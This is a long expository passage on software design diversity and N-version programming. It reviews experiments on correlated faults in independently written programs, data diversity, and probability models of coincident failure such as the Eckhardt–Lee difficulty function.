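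Lyu later tested a stricter process in a flight control project run by the University of Iowa and Rockwell. The coordinators sent every correction of the specification to all teams and checked that each team had acted on it. Teams asked an average of 11 questions, compared with 150 in the NASA project, which suggests a clearer specification. After the first acceptance test, the average three-version system was about 13 times as reliable as a single version, and about 58 times as reliable when the voting system could also correct the internal state of a version that had gone wrong.

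Bishop credits the improvement to better programs, which had fewer shared faults, and those faults affected fewer versions. This supports Avizienis's claim that process matters, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the process, because the Iowa project also had a different problem and different programmers from NASA's. Bishop also concludes that dependent failures still limited the gain from an arbitrary triple of versions in the NASA, UCLA and Iowa projects.

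### Thousands of programs from an online judge

Even NASA's 20 versions give only a rough idea of how dependence changes with the quality of the programs. Online judges, which are websites that publish programming problems and automatically mark anyone's solutions against secret test data, offer far more versions. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (van der Meulen, 2008) uses an archive of about 2.5 million programs that Miguel Revilla had collected at the judge he ran at the University of Valladolid. The journal article *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs* (van der Meulen and Revilla, 2008) covers 36,123 programs written to a single specification.

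The site offered about 1,500 problems, of which van der Meulen analysed more than sixty. He chose problems with at least 1,000 submissions, a single correct output for every input, and inputs that a computer could easily generate. He then applied four rules to the programs:

- The judge had managed to compile and run the program within its limits of time and memory.
- The program gave the right answer to at least one input.
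- It was its author's first submission, because later attempts by the same person tend to contain the same faults.
- It was no larger than 40 kilobytes.

For most problems, van der Meulen ran each program on 2,500 or 10,000 inputs and compared the outputs with those of a program he had selected as correct. The judge was not always reliable, as for one problem it accepted both 3 and 8 as the last non-zero digit of 9375!, and he had to write a program to find out which was right.

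One problem asks for the longest sequence that a simple arithmetic rule produces from any starting number in a given range. Of the 13,575 people who tried it, 8,069 submitted an incorrect program first. Van der Meulen grouped programs that gave the same outputs on every input, and the incorrect ones fell into 1,012 groups. Only a few of these groups were large, so many people working independently wrote programs that behaved identically.

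To see how the benefit of a second version depends on quality, van der Meulen started with all the programs for a problem and removed the worst ones step by step. At each step he calculated the average failure probability p of a single program and the failure probability of a randomly chosen pair, counting the pair as failing when both programs failed. If the programs failed independently, adding the second would reduce the failure probability by a factor of p/p² = 1/p, which is 10 for programs that fail on a tenth of their inputs and 10,000 for programs that fail on one in 10,000.

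Pairs of poor programs came close to the gain in reliability that independence predicts, which agrees with Kelly's results at UCLA, but pairs of good programs fell far below it. For reliable programs, a second version cut the failure probability by a factor of only about 100 on average, because the remaining faults were increasingly correlated. The 1986 data are consistent with this. The average pair failed 54 times less often than the average single version, while independence predicts a factor of nearly 2,000.

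A calculation shows why the gain can stop growing. Suppose that one program in a hundred has a certain fault and all the others are correct. The chance that both members of a pair have the fault is one in 10,000, and such a pair fails on the same inputs as a single faulty program. The average pair is therefore 100 times as reliable as the average single program. If the fault affects fewer inputs, p falls and the gain predicted under independence rises, but the actual gain remains 100.

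Van der Meulen also tested forced diversity by pairing programs written in different languages, using C, C++ and Pascal. Language affected the mistakes people made: Pascal programmers almost never got a counting loop wrong, while C and C++ programmers made many different mistakes in theirs. Yet mixing languages gave little extra gain over pairing two programs in the same language. Bishop's earlier review of the controlled experiments had similarly concluded that strongly typed languages such as Ada led to fewer faults, but that the choice of language had little effect on how many faults the versions shared.

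C and C++ are similar languages, so the result does not rule out larger gains from languages that make programmers think differently, or from other kinds of forced diversity. Popov, Stankovic and Strigini (2012), in *An Empirical Study of the Effectiveness of 'Forcing Diversity'*, still described the effectiveness of such measures, alone and combined, as an open question.

The archive provides larger samples than the earlier experiments but less control over how people worked. Its programmers came from all over the world, about half from Asia and a quarter from Europe, so a shared classroom cannot explain the shared failures. Most were probably students, with an average age of about 22, and nobody knows which of them worked together or copied. Their programs were shorter than those of the 1986 experiment. The judge reported little more than whether a program was right or wrong, so the programmers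 debugged in an unusual way.

Van der Meulen's inputs were random or covered a whole range of values, and did not follow the pattern of use in a real system. He also left out programs that crashed or ran too long. He raised reliability by discarding the worst programs, which is not how an engineer improves a program. The factor of 100 is therefore the typical gain across many small problems, and cannot be used as an estimate for a flight controller.

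Studies of commercial software avoid the objection that the programmers were students, but they do not show a comparable gain from diversity. Van der Meulen describes a study in which Les Hatton and Andy Roberts ran the same data through nine commercial packages for processing seismic measurements. The results differed in the first or second decimal place, entirely because of software errors, and the differences were not random. Ilir Gashi examined bug reports for four database servers and found very few bugs that affected more than one product, and none that caused failures in more than two. Gashi's findings are encouraging for diversity among large products with separate histories, but bug reports cover only the faults that users noticed and do not show how often two servers would fail on the same query.

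In 1988 Anderson and colleagues came closer to measuring a gain in professional work, using a command and control system that professional programmers built to normal commercial standards. The system had several kinds of fault tolerance, including one that checked a program's result and switched to an alternative program if the check failed. Fault tolerance masked 74% of the failures, roughly a fourfold reduction, which is about the same as Bishop's figure for the average NASA triple.

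### Several dependent versions or one good one

These results don't make redundancy useless. Hatton, who had also reanalysed the 1986 data, argued in 1997 that critics were making the wrong comparison. Buyers can't get independent versions, so the real choice is between several dependent versions and one carefully made program that takes the whole budget. Hatton argued that the several versions may still be better. Going by the 1986 data, a team with three times the budget would have to cut its program's failure rate by a factor of 11 to 19 to match the average three-version system. Van der Meulen and Revilla (2005) also favoured diversity, writing that the possible gain appears higher than anyone can achieve by trying to write one highly reliable program.

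The archive gives this argument some support. When a program for the sequence problem had a single fault, only 33% of resubmissions corrected it, and 65% did not change the program's behaviour. Reliability improved with each attempt, but by less each time. If the same happens to a professional team, extra work on one program will soon bring little improvement, while a second programmer may not have made the mistake that the first cannot find. However, a professional team has better tools than the judge's brief verdicts and can review its code with a colleague.

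Bishop's figures from the Iowa project support the opposite conclusion. After the first acceptance test, seven of the 12 versions in his analysis had no known fault. His formula gives a 62% chance that a randomly drawn triple has a fault-free majority (his table prints 68%), only slightly higher than the 58% chance that a single version is fault-free. After a second acceptance test, 11 of the 12 versions had no known fault, which raised a single version's chance of being fault-free to 92%, well above the chance of a fault-free majority in a triple of the less tested versions.

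That comparison somewhat understates the benefit of voting, which also masks many failures when two versions have different faults. Voting after the first test reduced failures 13-fold, as already mentioned, while the second test reduced faults per thousand lines tenfold, from about 0.5 to 0.05. These figures don't show which method did more, because one measures failures and the other measures faults. But the gains look similar, and a round of testing probably costs less than writing two more programs.

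Timothy Shimeall and Leveson compared voting with fault removal directly. Knight and Leveson wrote in 1990 that no other university experiment had tried to find out whether the money for N-version programming would be better spent on another technique. Bishop reports that in Shimeall and Leveson's 1988 paper on five ways of detecting faults, running the versions against each other and voting exposed 123 of 270 faults, and no other method exposed more.

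Voting detected fewer than half of the known faults, but testing did not replace it, since testing was also likely to miss the faults behind correlated failures. The comparison used only eight versions of a single program, so it can't establish in general how a third version compares with another month of testing. Van der Meulen did measure one cheaper alternative to a second version, the run-time check, a short piece of code that tests whether an output is plausible. Such checks reduced failures, but by much less than a second version and far less consistently, because whether a check matched the programmers' mistakes was largely a matter of luck.

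Bishop's calculation suggests that improving individual versions and voting among several of them each make the other more valuable. If only half of all versions are fault-free, a set of three is no more likely to have a fault-free majority than a single version is to be fault-free. At 90%, the set's risk of lacking a fault-free majority is about a third of a single version's risk of being faulty, and at 99% it is about a thirtieth.

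Several versions can also help to remove faults before the system goes into service. In the Project on Diverse Software, teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a program to shut down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. When researchers later reran the experiment, they compared the three programs' outputs, investigated every disagreement regardless of how a vote would have gone, and retested after each repair. They found 31 of 33 faults, a much higher share than in Shimeall and Leveson's study, which counted a fault as detected only if a majority outvoted it. The cross-checking also exposed a fault shared by those programs from the original project that everyone had believed were perfect. An incorrect acceptance test had failed to catch it.

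## What the shared faults were

To explain why the versions failed together, Knight and Leveson worked with Susan Brilliant, a graduate student at Virginia, to trace the failures of the 27 launch programs to 45 faults in the code. They matched faults to failures by switching the correction for each fault on or off. Bishop counts eight mistakes that occurred in more than one version, the most widespread in four.

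### Shared mistakes and private ones

The launch program often has to compare two angles, and four programmers made the mistake of comparing their cosines instead. The cosine is easier to compute from coordinates than the angle itself, and between 0 and 180 degrees a larger angle always has a smaller cosine, so comparing cosines would give the right answer in exact arithmetic. It can fail in practice because the comparison function that all the students had to use worked to limited precision, and near 0 and 180 degrees the cosine hardly changes as the angle changes. Suppose the function ignores differences below one in a million. It would distinguish an angle of 0.001 radians from zero, since the difference is a thousand times the tolerance, but it would treat the cosine of that angle, 0.9999995, as equal to 1, the cosine of zero.

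This fault made each of the four versions fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made more than one of them fail on only eight of the million inputs. If the failures had been independent, the expected number of such inputs would have been less than one, so they were not independent. Still, those eight are less than 1% of the 1,255 inputs on which versions failed together. Which borderline cases go wrong probably depends on the order in which each program does its arithmetic, and the four programmers were free to choose different orders.

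Another shared mistake was to leave out a case when testing whether three radar points lie on a straight line. A program can take one point as the corner of an angle and compare the directions of the other two. The points are in line if the angle is zero, with the other two on the same side of the corner, or 180 degrees, with the corner between them. More than one programmer tested only for zero. This omission caused one version to fail 231 times and another to fail 37 times, always on inputs where the first also failed. Knight and Leveson attribute the difference to the algorithms surrounding the fault. For instance, a program that tried each point in turn as the corner would find an angle of zero at one of the outer points, so the omission would do no harm.

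Knight and Leveson contrast these mistakes with faults that were unique to one version. One programmer wrote a function that sometimes returned without setting its value, so the program used whatever was in memory and failed 607 times. Another programmer passed three points to a function and gave the second point the y-coordinate of the first, which caused 1,297 failures. Several versions contained a wrong array index of this sort, but Knight and Leveson class these faults as unique, so the programmers must have made them in different places.

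### Unlike faults that fail together

Shared mistakes cannot explain all the coincident failures. Five or more versions failed together on 119 inputs, but by Bishop's count no mistake occurred in more than four versions, so at least two different mistakes must have caused the failures on each of those inputs.

Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, found two kinds of correlated fault. In some cases the programmers had made equivalent logical errors, which suggested that some parts of the problem were harder than others. In other cases the errors looked different but still caused correlated failures. This puzzled the researchers at first, because some of the faults lay in unrelated parts of the programs. They concluded that certain special inputs cause difficulty in several parts of the solution. In their reply to critics, Knight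 and Leveson explain that the faults are connected by what the programs have to compute for that input, not by the faulty statements. For example, if two radar points coincide, one program might divide by zero when it computes an angle, while another goes wrong in a routine that measures the area of a triangle.

Bishop describes a cause of joint failure that does not depend on any part of the problem being hard for programmers. In a follow-up to the Project on Diverse Software, researchers took early versions of the reactor programs, switched on pairs of faults and compared the rate of joint failure with what independence predicts. For several pairs of apparently unrelated faults, the rate exceeded the prediction by nearly the same factor. These faults all affected an output that was "yes" if any one of several conditions held. If a program gets one condition wrong, the error affects such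 an output only when all the other conditions are false. Let s be the probability that they are all false, and suppose that two versions get a condition wrong independently, with probabilities a and b. Their failure rates are a·s and b·s. They fail together with probability a·b·s, while independence predicts a·b·s². The true rate is 1/s times the prediction, whatever a and b are. If the other conditions are all false only 2% of the time, the versions fail together 50 times as often as independence predicts.

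The launch problem contains many tests of this form, since most of its conditions hold if any group of radar points meets a criterion. A wrong calculation for one group makes no difference when another group meets the criterion. This may be why the wrong array index caused so few failures, which surprised Knight and Leveson. Bishop reports that masking could multiply joint failures in the launch programs by a factor of ten to a hundred, and calls the problem something of a worst case. The average pair of 1986 versions failed together about 36 times as often as they would have if their failures were independent, so masking could in principle account for most of the excess, although shared mistakes certainly contributed.

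Masking can't explain all coincident failures in other programs. NASA's sensor programs mostly do arithmetic, which leaves little room for masking, but two dissimilar faults still caused many coincident failures. Both were in the module that decides which sensors have failed, and either one could make a program use too many sensors or too few. Such errors are likely when a sensor's status changes, so the faulty versions tended to fail in bursts at the same moments.

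Two programs can also have faults in matching parts without ever failing together. The follow-up to the Project on Diverse Software included pairs of faults in similar functions that never caused a joint failure, because one function erred only by returning 1 instead of 0 and the other only by returning 0 instead of 1. *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2000) concludes that no general rule links what a defect looks like to the inputs on which it causes failure. Finding different bugs in the code of two versions therefore doesn't establish that they will fail separately.

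In *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987), a progress report to NASA, Brilliant and Knight write that faults with identical failure behaviour were very rare in the 1986 programs. Far more often, two faults caused the same wrong output on some inputs and separate failures on others. Brilliant and Knight had initially thought it dangerous to test versions by comparing them with one another, but because the failures overlap only partly, a tester who runs enough inputs will eventually reach one where the versions disagree.

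### Where shared faults come from

The specification is an obvious possible source of shared faults, because every programmer reads it. Bishop finds that it was the major cause of common faults in most of the early experiments. At the nuclear research centre in Karlsruhe, three teams wrote reactor shutdown programs with 104 faults between them, of which 12 came from the specification. Acceptance testing removed 84 of the 92 other faults but only two of the 12 from the specification, leaving 18 faults in total.

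In the Project on Diverse Software, all the faults researchers found by running the three finished programs against one another came from omissions and ambiguities in the requirements. Five occurred in only one version, because the programmers had interpreted the document differently, and only two occurred in two versions. An ambiguity leads programmers to the same mistake when the wrong reading is the natural one. A specification that is clear but wrong is more dangerous, since every careful programmer will follow it and the versions will agree on the wrong result.

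In Knight and Leveson's opinion, none of the common faults in their experiment involved an unclear or inconsistent requirement. They were judging a specification they had rewritten themselves, but the examples support them. For instance, no reading of the specification would justify treating three points as not lying on a line because the middle one is the corner. Ambiguous specifications can cause shared faults, but programmers also share faults when the specification is clear.

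Knight and Leveson offer two other explanations. The first is that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, which they had suspected and which led them to run the experiment. Their questionnaire gives this some support, since the students named surprisingly similar parts of the problem as the most difficult. The second is that programmers may make plenty of unique mistakes, but compilers and tests catch those and leave the common ones, which reflect typical human misconceptions. The Karlsruhe figures fit the second explanation well, at least for specification faults.

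The 1986 programs provide weaker evidence that testing removes unique faults more often than shared ones. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson describe caused between 37 and 231 failures per version, and the unique ones caused 607 and 1,297, so testers would have found the shared faults harder to catch. But Knight and Leveson chose these four faults as illustrations. The acceptance test can't have removed many faults, since even the one that caused 1,297 failures had a 77% chance of surviving it. If anything removed the unique faults, it was mostly the students' own debugging.

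These explanations are compatible, but they would send different patterns of wrong answers to the voter. A hard input leads many programmers to make mistakes, but not necessarily the same ones, so their programs' outputs may differ when the answer is a number. Programmers who share a misconception tend to write programs that give the same wrong answer.

Brilliant and colleagues concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce the faults behind correlated failures. The NASA engineer Prokop quotes them as counting different programming languages among these minor differences. Van der Meulen's later results for C, C++ and Pascal agree with this.

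### Running the same program on a different input

If many coincident failures occur on special inputs, an engineer can try to avoid those inputs instead of writing another program. Ammann and Knight (1988), in *Data diversity*, proposed running one program on several slightly different versions of the same input. Jim Gray had already noticed that some failures in a commercial system disappeared when it ran the same inputs again, because events happened in a different order. He called these faults "Heisenbugs". Ammann and Knight wanted to change the conditions deliberately, by altering the input.

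Their method depends on re-expression, which means replacing an input with another that carries the same information for the program's purpose. A sensor has limited precision, so a control program can usually accept a reading of 20.31 in place of 20.30. If only the relative positions of some points matter, the program can rotate them all or move them together. Ammann and Knight proposed two ways of using this:

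- In a retry block, the program runs normally and a separate check, the acceptance test, examines the result. If the result fails the check, the system re-expresses the input and runs the same program again, until a result passes or time runs out.
- In an N-copy system, several copies of the program run on differently re-expressed inputs and a voter chooses among the outputs.

Whether re-expression works depends on the failure region, the set of inputs on which a fault makes the program fail. Ammann and Knight mapped slices of the regions for two of the 1986 faults by varying two coordinates and holding the rest fixed. The regions were solid, with no correct points inside them at the resolution used. They differed enormously in size, with one slice scanned in steps of 0.2 and the other in steps of a millionth.

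Suppose that the program fails on an input with probability p, and let Q be the probability that a re-expressed version of a failing input also fails. Q varies among failing inputs because re-expression is more likely to move an input out of a failure region if the input is near the edge. If the acceptance test never errs, a retry block with n retries fails with probability p × E[Qⁿ], where E is the average over failing inputs.

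In a pilot study, Ammann and Knight estimated this average for seven of the 1986 faults. They moved every radar point a fixed distance in a random direction, on a plane where coordinates ran from −40 to 40. For each failing input, they estimated Q from 50 re-expressions. Retries eliminated four of the seven faults at every distance they tried. The table, based on the draft in Knight's progress report, gives the share of the original failure probability that remained for the other three.

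| Fault | One retry, moved 0.001 | One retry, moved 0.01 | One retry, moved 0.1 | Three retries, moved 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 7.1 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| 9.1 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.07 |

Moving the input farther worked better, and so did retrying more times, though with diminishing returns. One retry at a distance of 0.01 left 59% of the failures from fault 7.1. Three retries would have left 21% if their outcomes had been independent, but they left 29%, because inputs deep inside the failure region tended to fail every time. Like separate versions, re-expressed copies of an input can therefore fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

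The method also worked on failures that a second version would not have corrected. The first digit of each fault's number appears to identify its version, since the numbering matches the count of faults per version. If so, both faults of version 8 were among the four that retries eliminated by moving the radar points a thousandth of a unit. Version 20, from Irvine, had failed on every input that made version 8 fail, so pairing the two would have given no protection on those inputs.

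These are estimates for seven faults in one kind of program, and they assume a perfect acceptance test. For a program that answers yes or no, a test that catches every wrong answer must solve nearly the same problem as the program. An N-copy system needs no such test, but its copies can receive inputs on different sides of a boundary where the correct answer changes, so they may disagree even when none is faulty. This matters for faults like the cosine comparison, which cause failures in borderline cases.

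Data diversity also does little against a fault with a wide failure region, such as fault 6.2. If a programmer misreads "distance from the runway" as distance along the ground when the specification means distance through the air, the program will be wrong over a broad range of positions, and changing the sensor readings slightly will not move the input out of that range. The same is true of most misread requirements. Some inputs, such as account numbers, cannot be changed even slightly without changing their meaning.

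A programmer can sometimes find an exact relation instead. The sine of an angle equals the sine of 180 degrees minus that angle, so a program that computes sines can check itself at two points that are far apart. Knight, Ammann and Santos, in *The Effectiveness of Data Diversity As An Error Detection*, detect errors by running the same software on inputs whose outputs should be equal or simply related and looking for unexpected differences. *Using Metamorphic Relations* (2025) extends the idea to designs for fault-tolerant systems, using properties that must hold among several inputs and their outputs. An exact relation doesn't reveal an error if the wrong results also satisfy it. For example, a program that mistakenly computes cosine squared instead of sine will give the same wrong answer at both points.

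### Slips and misconceptions

Littlewood and Strigini distinguish two features of human error that affect separately written programs differently. Errors are partly random, so even the same person repeating a task will make somewhat different errors. But the task also makes some errors more likely than others, and there may be a mistake that most people make.

Psychologists call a failure to carry out a correct decision a slip, such as typing the wrong index when the programmer knew which point was meant. A misconception is a wrong belief that the programmer acts on correctly, such as thinking that comparing cosines is always equivalent to comparing angles. Slips vary from one attempt to the next, but a misconception recurs in the work of everyone who holds it.

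Whether a mistake is a misconception or a slip matters when deciding whom to ask for another version. Four of the 27 students, or 15%, made the cosine mistake. If three authors drawn at random from such a population each write a version, the chance that at least two make the mistake is 3f² − 2f³ with f = 0.15, or about 6%. If one author writes all three and the mistake is a misconception, all three versions are faulty or none are, so the chance of a faulty majority stays at 15%. If the mistake is instead a slip that the author makes 15% of the time, three fresh attempts by the same author bring the chance down to 6%.

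Using separate authors protects against a misconception only if few of them share it. Littlewood and Strigini imagine a fault so natural that it affects 90% of versions. Both programs in a pair would contain it 81% of the time, which is hardly better than a single program. With three versions and a vote, the faulty programs would form a majority 97% of the time, so the vote would be worse than a single program. They say that nobody knows whether many projects contain such faults, but reason that good projects rarely produce programs that fail often, so any faults of this kind must seldom cause a failure.

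It is not always clear which kind of error caused a fault. The programmers who left out the 180-degree case may have believed that only a zero angle indicated a straight line, or may have known about both cases and forgotten one. Knight and Leveson blame a lack of understanding of geometry, but also call the omission an incomplete case analysis. Asking the same programmers to write that part again would help distinguish the two explanations, since a misconception should produce the same omission.

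Slips can also do harm. Littlewood and Strigini cite telephone outages in 1991 whose causes included a "6" in the code in place of a "D".

Managers may be able to change which mistakes are likely by changing how they present the task. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, players move rings between pegs and may never put a larger ring on a smaller one. Littlewood and Strigini describe a laboratory study in which people found the puzzle much easier with cups of liquid instead of rings, because the rule became obvious. A different notation or division of the work might likewise prevent a misconception in one team, but it can also create new difficulties. A team that may not use pointers, variables that hold memory addresses, cannot make pointer mistakes, but it may have to write more complicated code elsewhere. The restriction makes a pair of versions more reliable only if mistakes caused by the more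 complicated code affect different inputs from the other team's pointer mistakes.

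## Probability models of coincident failure

Separately written programs can fail together because of shared misconceptions, special inputs or conditions that mask one another. A probability model can represent the combined effect of these causes, without distinguishing them, as how likely a version is to fail on each input. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) built such a model at NASA in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a year before Knight and Leveson published their full paper. An earlier model, by Avizienis and two co-authors, represented dependence between versions by a single correlation factor. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that one number was enough, because the chance of a shared wrong output probably varies from input to input.

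### The difficulty function

Suppose every programmer a company might plausibly hire writes a program to the same specification, each working alone. For any input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of these programs that fail on x, so θ(x) = 0.07 if seven in a hundred fail. This is also the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on x. Eckhardt and Lee called θ the intensity of coincident errors, and later researchers call it the difficulty function. It includes every failure regardless of cause, so two programs with unrelated faults add to θ(x) just as two programs with the same fault do.

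Difficulty in this sense depends on the programmers and their methods as well as on the problem. Heavier testing, for example, changes which programs the company is likely to produce, and therefore changes θ.

The model rests on two assumptions. The versions are random, separate draws from the population of possible programs, and the inputs are random, separate draws from a fixed distribution that describes how people use the system. Eckhardt and Lee also assume a perfect voter and count a lost majority as a failure. The average version then fails with probability

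p = E[θ(X)],

where X is a randomly chosen input and E denotes the average over inputs.

### Why separately drawn versions fail together

Take a particular input x and draw two versions. Because the draws are separate, learning that the first version fails on x does not change the probability that the second one does. Both fail with probability θ(x)². This is as much independence as isolating the programmers could ever achieve. In service, though, the input varies, so the probability that the pair fails together is the average of θ(x)² over inputs. The variance of θ is E[θ²] − (E[θ])², which means that

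P(both fail) = E[θ(X)²] = p² + Var(θ).

The variance of θ is never negative, and it is zero only if θ has the same value on every input that occurs in service. Versions therefore fail independently, on average, only if all inputs are equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee thought this unlikely in most applications. Anyone who uses the independence formula implicitly assumes equal difficulty, because the formula comes from replacing θ(x) with the average p for every input.

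Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the result with two similar coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, so assuming independence gives a 25% chance of two tails. The actual chance is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6², or 26%. Neither coin affects the other, but a tail on the first coin makes the 0.6 condition more likely, which raises the chance of a tail on the second coin.

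Likewise, the failure of one version is evidence that the input is hard. Once the first version has failed, the chance that the second also fails is the joint probability divided by p, or p + Var(θ)/p. The average pair of the 1986 programs failed together on 13.0 inputs per million, while independence predicts 0.36, so the standard deviation of θ was roughly 0.0036, five times its average. When one version had failed, the chance that another failed on the same input was about 1.9%, compared with 0.07% for a random input.

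Dependence comes from variation in θ, and θ need not be high. If every input caused 30% of programs to fail, the programs would be poor but would fail independently. Poor programs also have a lower limit on dependence. Since θ never exceeds 1, E[θ²] is at most p, so a pair can fail together at most 1/p times as often as independence predicts. That limit is 3.7 for Kelly's failure rate of 27% and about 1,400 for the average program in the 1986 experiment. This helps to explain why researchers found near-independence among poor programs and strong dependence among good ones.

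### A worked example

Suppose that 99% of inputs are easy, with θ = 0.0001, and 1% are hard, with θ = 0.07. Even a hard input defeats only seven programs in a hundred. The average version fails with probability

p = 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.07 = 0.000799.

Two versions fail together with probability

0.99 × 0.0001² + 0.01 × 0.07² = 0.000049.

If the two versions failed independently, they would fail together with probability p², or 0.00000064. In this model they fail together about 77 times as often. Hard inputs cause 88% of a single version's failures, and the second version fails on a hard input 7% of the time. When one version fails, the second therefore has about a 6% chance of failing on the same input, up from 0.08%.

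A three-version system with majority voting fails on an input with probability 3θ² − 2θ³. This is 0.014 on a hard input and negligible on an easy one, so the system's overall failure rate is about 0.00014. It is 5.7 times as reliable as a single version, but would be more than 400 times as reliable if the versions failed independently. A five-version system fails at a rate of 0.000031, compared with 0.000000005 under independence.

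Eckhardt and Lee had no data from which to estimate θ, so they assumed a distribution they thought reasonable. Almost 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and each of the rest causes between 1% and 10% of programs to fail, with the harder inputs rarer. The average version fails on two of every 10,000 inputs. Bringing the system's failure rate below one in a billion would take five versions if they failed independently, but it takes 17 versions drawn from this population.

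A better development process can increase or reduce the gain from adding a second version. In the example with two kinds of input, a pair that fails only when both versions fail does so 16 times less often than a single version. If the company halves θ on every input, the gain doubles to 33. If it removes all failures on easy inputs and leaves the hard ones alone, the gain falls to 14. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Design Diversity*, found both effects in experimental data. In the Knight–Leveson experiment, the more reliable versions seemed to gain more from being combined, but in the NASA experiment, the gains were smaller under the patterns of use in which versions were more reliable.

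### The limit for many versions

On a given input, the number of failures among N versions behaves like the number of tails in N throws of a coin that lands tails with probability θ(x). As N grows, the proportion of failing versions settles near θ(x). If θ(x) is below one half, the probability of a failing majority shrinks towards zero. If it is above one half, the probability rises towards one, because most programmers get that input wrong and a larger sample only represents them more faithfully. At exactly one half, an odd number of versions fails half the time. Averaged over inputs, the failure probability of the voted system therefore tends to

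P(θ > ½) + ½ P(θ = ½).

A moderate number of versions sometimes brings the failure rate below this limit, but the rate rises back toward the limit as more versions are added. The next table shows this by adding a rare third kind of input to the worked example. One input in 100,000 now has θ = 0.6, which raises the average version's failure rate by less than 1%.

| Versions | Failures per million inputs, easy and hard inputs only | Failures per million inputs, with the rare inputs added |
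|---|---|---|
| 1 | 799 | 805 |
| 3 | 140 | 147 |
| 5 | 31 | 38 |
| 7 | 7.1 | 14 |
| 9 | 1.7 | 9.0 |
| 13 | 0.1 | 7.8 |
| 21 | under 0.001 | 8.3 |
| Limit | 0 | 10 |

Adding versions always helps if there are no rare inputs, but with them the best system has 13 versions, and every further pair makes it slightly worse. As versions are added, failures on ordinary hard inputs disappear, but failures on the rare inputs rise from 6 per million with one version to 6.5 with three and 8.3 with 21. Eckhardt and Lee constructed a similar example in which the best number of versions was seven.

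Voting can also be worse than a single version even with only three versions. Suppose that programs fail only on the rare inputs. The average version then fails on 6 inputs per million, and a majority vote of three versions fails on 6.5. If versions failed independently, voting would help whenever the average version failed on fewer than half of inputs. Here the average version is right on more than 99.999% of inputs, so meeting that condition doesn't guarantee that voting helps when θ varies.

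Eckhardt and Lee found that voting does not increase the average failure probability if inputs at every level of θ above one half are no more common than inputs equally far below it. Under this condition, the gains on inputs below one half at least offset the losses on inputs above it. For example, three-way voting lowers one input's failure probability from 0.1 to 0.028 and raises another's from 0.9 to 0.972, an equal gain and loss. The condition always holds if no input would cause more than half the programmers' versions to fail. It is sufficient but not necessary, since voting also helped in the example where the best number of versions was seven, which violates it.

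The 1986 data suggest that such inputs are rare. No input caused more than eight of the 27 versions to fail, so the highest estimate of θ was about 30%. But a million random inputs would probably miss a class of inputs that occurs once in ten million, and inputs that rare may still matter for safety. The limit also depends on which versions vote, and it applies equally to replicate calls to a language model, which have their own difficulty function.

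A system that fails only when every version fails, such as one where any version can shut down a reactor, has a lower limit. It fails with probability E[θᴺ], which never increases as N grows and tends to the share of inputs on which every possible program fails.

### Two development methods

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that every version comes from the same population. In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Doug Miller extended the model to forced diversity. A company that imposes a programming language or a test procedure on a team changes which programs the team is likely to write. Each set of constraints, which Littlewood and Miller call a methodology, therefore has its own difficulty function.

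Let θA and θB be the difficulty functions of two methods and pA and pB their averages. If a team using method A and a team using method B each write a version, the two versions fail together on input x with probability θA(x)θB(x). Averaging over inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θAθB] = pA·pB + Cov(θA, θB).

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the pair fails together less often than independence predicts. When the two methods are the same, the covariance becomes the variance and the formula reduces to Eckhardt and Lee's.

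Suppose that each method finds 1% of inputs hard, with θ = 0.07, and the rest easy, with θ = 0.0001, as before, but that the two sets of hard inputs do not overlap. Both methods still have p = 0.000799. On an input that is hard for one method, the pair fails together with probability 0.07 × 0.0001. The overall probability is

0.02 × 0.07 × 0.0001 + 0.98 × 0.0001² = 0.00000015.

This is about a quarter of the 0.00000064 expected if the versions failed independently, and less than 1/300 of the figure for two versions developed by the same method.

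Forced diversity does better than independence only if the inputs that are hard for A and those that are hard for B barely overlap. If 1% of the inputs that are hard for A are also hard for B, the overlap expected by chance, the covariance is zero. At 10% overlap, the pair fails together about eight times as often as independence predicts, but a tenth as often as two versions by the same method. Forced diversity can therefore greatly reduce coincident failures and still fall far short of independence.

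Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation from two sets of data. It was positive for the Knight–Leveson programs and negative for programs from an experiment with deliberately inserted errors. Littlewood and colleagues call the second case rather contrived, and they currently see no way to justify assuming negative correlation in a real application.

Because (θA − θB)² is never negative, a mixed pair's probability of coincident failure, E[θAθB], cannot exceed the average of the probabilities for two versions by method A, E[θA²], and two by method B, E[θB²]. If the two same-method pairs are equally reliable, a mixed pair is therefore at least as reliable as either. Salako (2012), in *Extensions to Models of Coincident Failure in Multiversion Software*, gives a result of this kind for a designer who is indifferent between the methods.

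The guarantee no longer holds when one method is much worse than the other. Suppose that programs written by method A can fail on only 1% of inputs, and fail on each of those with probability 0.01. Programs written by method B fail on those inputs with probability 0.05 and on all others with probability 0.1. Since B does better on the inputs where A can fail, the covariance is negative, and a mixed pair fails together on five inputs per million, whereas independence predicts about ten. But two versions written by method A would fail together on only one input per million, so choosing the methods whose failures correlate least would produce the less reliable system.

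Majority voting is a further exception. Littlewood and colleagues report that using more methods and spreading them evenly is best when one correct version is enough, but can be harmful when a system needs two correct versions out of three. In a constructed example, three rare kinds of input each occur once in a million inputs, and each of three methods fails with probability 0.9 on two of the kinds and never on the third. A different pair of methods is likely to fail on each kind.

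- A single version by any method fails on 1.8 inputs per million.
- Three versions by the same method fail on 1.94 per million under a majority vote, because θ is above one half on the inputs that matter.
- Three versions by three different methods fail on 2.43 per million. Every kind of input now defeats two of the three versions most of the time, while versions by a single method would all be safe on one kind.

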